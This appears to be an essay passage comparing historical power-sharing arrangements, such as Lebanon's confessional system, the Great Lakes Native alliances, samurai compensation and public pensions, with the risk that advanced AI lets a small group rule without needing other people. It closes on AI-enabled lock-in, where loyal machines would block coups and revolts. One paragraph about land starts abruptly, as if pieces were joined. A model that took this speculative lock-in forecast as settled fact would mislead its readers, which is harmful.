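Lebanon is hard to classify as a success or a failure. From 1943 its leaders reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian and the post of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim. Christians got six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio based on a 1932 census. The Muslim share of the population grew, but the government never held another census, and the ratio stayed the same. Civil war began in 1975 and lasted fifteen years. The outdated division of power gave many Muslims a reason to want a new system, but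 it wasn't the only cause of the war, since Palestinian fighters, Syria and Israel all took part.

Lebanon's Taif Agreement of 1989 divided parliamentary seats equally between Christians and Muslims. It also promised to stop allocating most public jobs by religion, as Fontana and colleagues note. Syrian troops stayed until 2005, and Hezbollah kept its weapons when other militias disarmed. The agreement did much more to stop Lebanon's leaders from fighting than to make them look after everyone else. The country has not had another full-scale civil war, but its leaders have often blocked one another and protected themselves. It had no president from October 2022 to January 2025. After the banks collapsed in 2019, ordinary people lost access to most of their savings. In 2020 an explosion at Beirut's port killed more than 200 people, although officials had known for years about the chemicals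 stored there.

The foreign guarantors Walter studied helped to secure peace, but Sambanis and two colleagues found that regional self-government was more likely to end in renewed war where foreigners had supported the rebels. A group with a powerful foreign backer may keep demanding more, and the government may doubt that any concession will satisfy the group. An AI company that supplied one side in a country's disputes could have a similar effect.

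Even the best written terms have to be enforced. *Power Sharing* (Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, 2019) found that formal rules reduced ethnic conflict mostly by getting leaders to share power in practice.

### Allies who were no longer needed

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for the worst outcome of advanced AI, though he thinks that outcome is unlikely. The Native American nations around the Great Lakes are a particularly useful case because Europeans needed them for more than a century.

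In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how the Native nations of the Great Lakes and the French worked out common customs from the late seventeenth century. The French wanted furs and allies against Britain, and the Native nations wanted goods, weapons and help against their own enemies. Neither side could force the other to obey. If a Native man killed a French trader, French law called for the killer's execution, while local custom allowed the killer's relatives to make amends with gifts. The two sides often settled on a mixture. The French governor acted as a "father", but in the local sense of someone who gave presents and settled quarrels rather than someone who gave orders.

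This arrangement treated its enemies harshly. The French and their allies nearly wiped out the Meskwaki in 1730, after falling out with them.

Britain defeated France in 1760 and soon cut back its presents to the Native nations, since it no longer had to compete for their support. The nations rose up in 1763 and captured eight forts, and the British brought the presents back. Even without a rival power to turn to, the nations could still inflict losses on Britain for mistreating them. After the American Revolution, two powers again competed for their support, because the British in Canada wanted allies against the United States. But after the War of 1812, Britain gave up its demand for a Native territory between Canada and the United States and stopped competing seriously for the nations' support.

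Ohio's settler population grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to 580,000 in 1820. The settlers wanted farms and had little use for fur traders or Native soldiers. The Potawatomi had treaties, but no one with power still had a reason to enforce them. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, and in 1838 militiamen marched about 850 Potawatomi from Indiana to Kansas. More than forty died on the way, most of them children.

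They also had valuable land that others could take, which made them worse off than people whose labour is merely unneeded. But machines might need land too, for factories and power stations.

The samurai, whom Carvalho mentions as a milder case, got compensation. Japan began conscripting commoners in 1873, and in 1876 it replaced the samurai's incomes with government bonds. This was a little like giving people capital when their work loses its value. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and the conscripts defeated them. Inflation soon reduced the value of the bonds. But many samurai were well educated and found work as officials, teachers or policemen. People replaced by machines could not do the same if machines did those jobs too.

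| Arrangement | Who shared power | Why excluding them was costly | What happened to outsiders | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magna Carta's committee | King and barons | The barons had castles and knights | Unfree peasants got little protection | War, within three months |
| England after 1688 | Crown and Parliament | The Crown needed taxes and loans | Irish Catholics lost land, and the slave trade grew | It didn't collapse, and more people slowly got the vote |
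| Venice after 1297 | Doge and noble families | The nobles controlled trade and the council | Other families lost the chance of a seat and the best trade | Conquest by Napoleon |
| Concert of Europe | Five great powers | Each had an army and possible allies | Belgium gained protection, and Kraków lost its independence | The Crimean War and German unification |
| Lebanon since 1943 | Leaders of religious groups | They had armed followers and foreign friends | Ordinary people had little protection from their leaders' failures | Civil war in 1975, then a revised agreement |
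| Great Lakes alliance | France and Native nations | Each needed the other for trade and war | The Meskwaki came close to destruction | France's defeat, and later the loss of British support |

Six well-known cases can't show how often such arrangements succeed. But in all of them, the members could fight or withhold money, and outsiders did best when a member had its own reason to protect them.

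### Why pensioners are safe

Pensioners seem to be an exception. They neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend about 8% of their output on public pensions. Trammell and Ho treat this as a hopeful sign, but whether it is one depends on why pensioners get the money.

Older people can vote, and they do so in large numbers. In the United States, the official poverty rate among people over 65 fell from 35% in 1959 to 9% in 2019. Among children, who can't vote, it fell from 27% to 14%. But votes don't seem to be the whole explanation. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared democracies with dictatorships that had similar incomes and age structures, and found that the two spent similar shares of their output on pensions.

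A dictator may pay pensions because workers value them. Bismarck introduced old-age pensions in Germany in 1889, hoping to draw workers away from the socialists. In 1981 Chile's military government moved workers to private retirement accounts but let the armed forces keep their state pensions. Both governments still needed the people these policies affected.

Family ties also help protect people who are old or disabled, because nearly all of them have relatives who work or vote. Most workers have parents, for example, and would have to support them if the state didn't. Family ties would protect far fewer people if power belonged to a small group. If 10,000 people owned all the machines and each looked after 100 relatives and friends, they would protect a million people, or about one in every 8,200 people on Earth.

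Shared norms can protect people who have neither votes nor powerful relatives. Many countries support adults with severe intellectual disabilities who will never work and may not be able to vote. But norms can fail when a government turns against such people. The Nazi government, whose propaganda called disabled people a burden on workers, had killed about 70,000 of them in gas chambers by August 1941. Families and clergy protested, and Bishop von Galen warned that badly wounded soldiers might be next. Hitler stopped the gassings, but doctors and nurses kept killing patients by starvation and injection. The protests had some effect at a time when the government needed public support for a war.

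Foreign aid gives a rough idea of what norms achieve without votes or family ties. Rich countries give foreigners about 0.3% of their income, a small fraction of what they spend on pensions, and some of that aid serves the donors' own interests. The same share could support everyone if output grew about 460-fold, but aid is easy to cut. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, and the people who lost medicine or food had no vote in the decision.

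Votes, families and norms probably reinforce one another. A worker who votes for pensions may be thinking of her mother, her own old age and what she considers decent. People who lost their jobs to machines would keep all three protections at first, as long as elections still decided what the government did. They would be in a much better position than the Potawatomi were. But no country has yet shown that it would keep paying pensions if it needed neither pensioners' labour nor workers'.

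### Where the likeness fails

Every ruler in these cases needed subordinates. John couldn't hold his castles without knights, and the doge couldn't sail a fleet alone. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) divides past rebellions into those in which the ruler's supporters took part or stood aside, and those that succeeded even though the supporters resisted. Loyal machines would rule out the first kind, and a large enough army of them would prevent the second.

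Past regimes could also change when their rulers died. Magna Carta might have become a forgotten peace treaty if King John had lived another twenty years, because the regents who governed after his death revived it when they needed support. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, because most lost power in other ways first. If machines protected a ruler from coups and revolts, ageing would be one of the few remaining causes of regime change, and better medicine might remove that too.

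No past technology could make a victory permanent. Japan almost eliminated guns during its long isolation, but its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A single power that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals that could force it to change course like this. New inventions might not help its opponents either, if it had far more machines than they did and could watch what they built.

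Poland became independent again in 1918, 123 years after the last partition, because war and revolution had brought down all three empires that divided it. Russian soldiers had refused to fire on crowds in 1917, and German sailors had mutinied the next year. If machines had replaced those soldiers and sailors, the empires might have survived and Poland might still not be independent.
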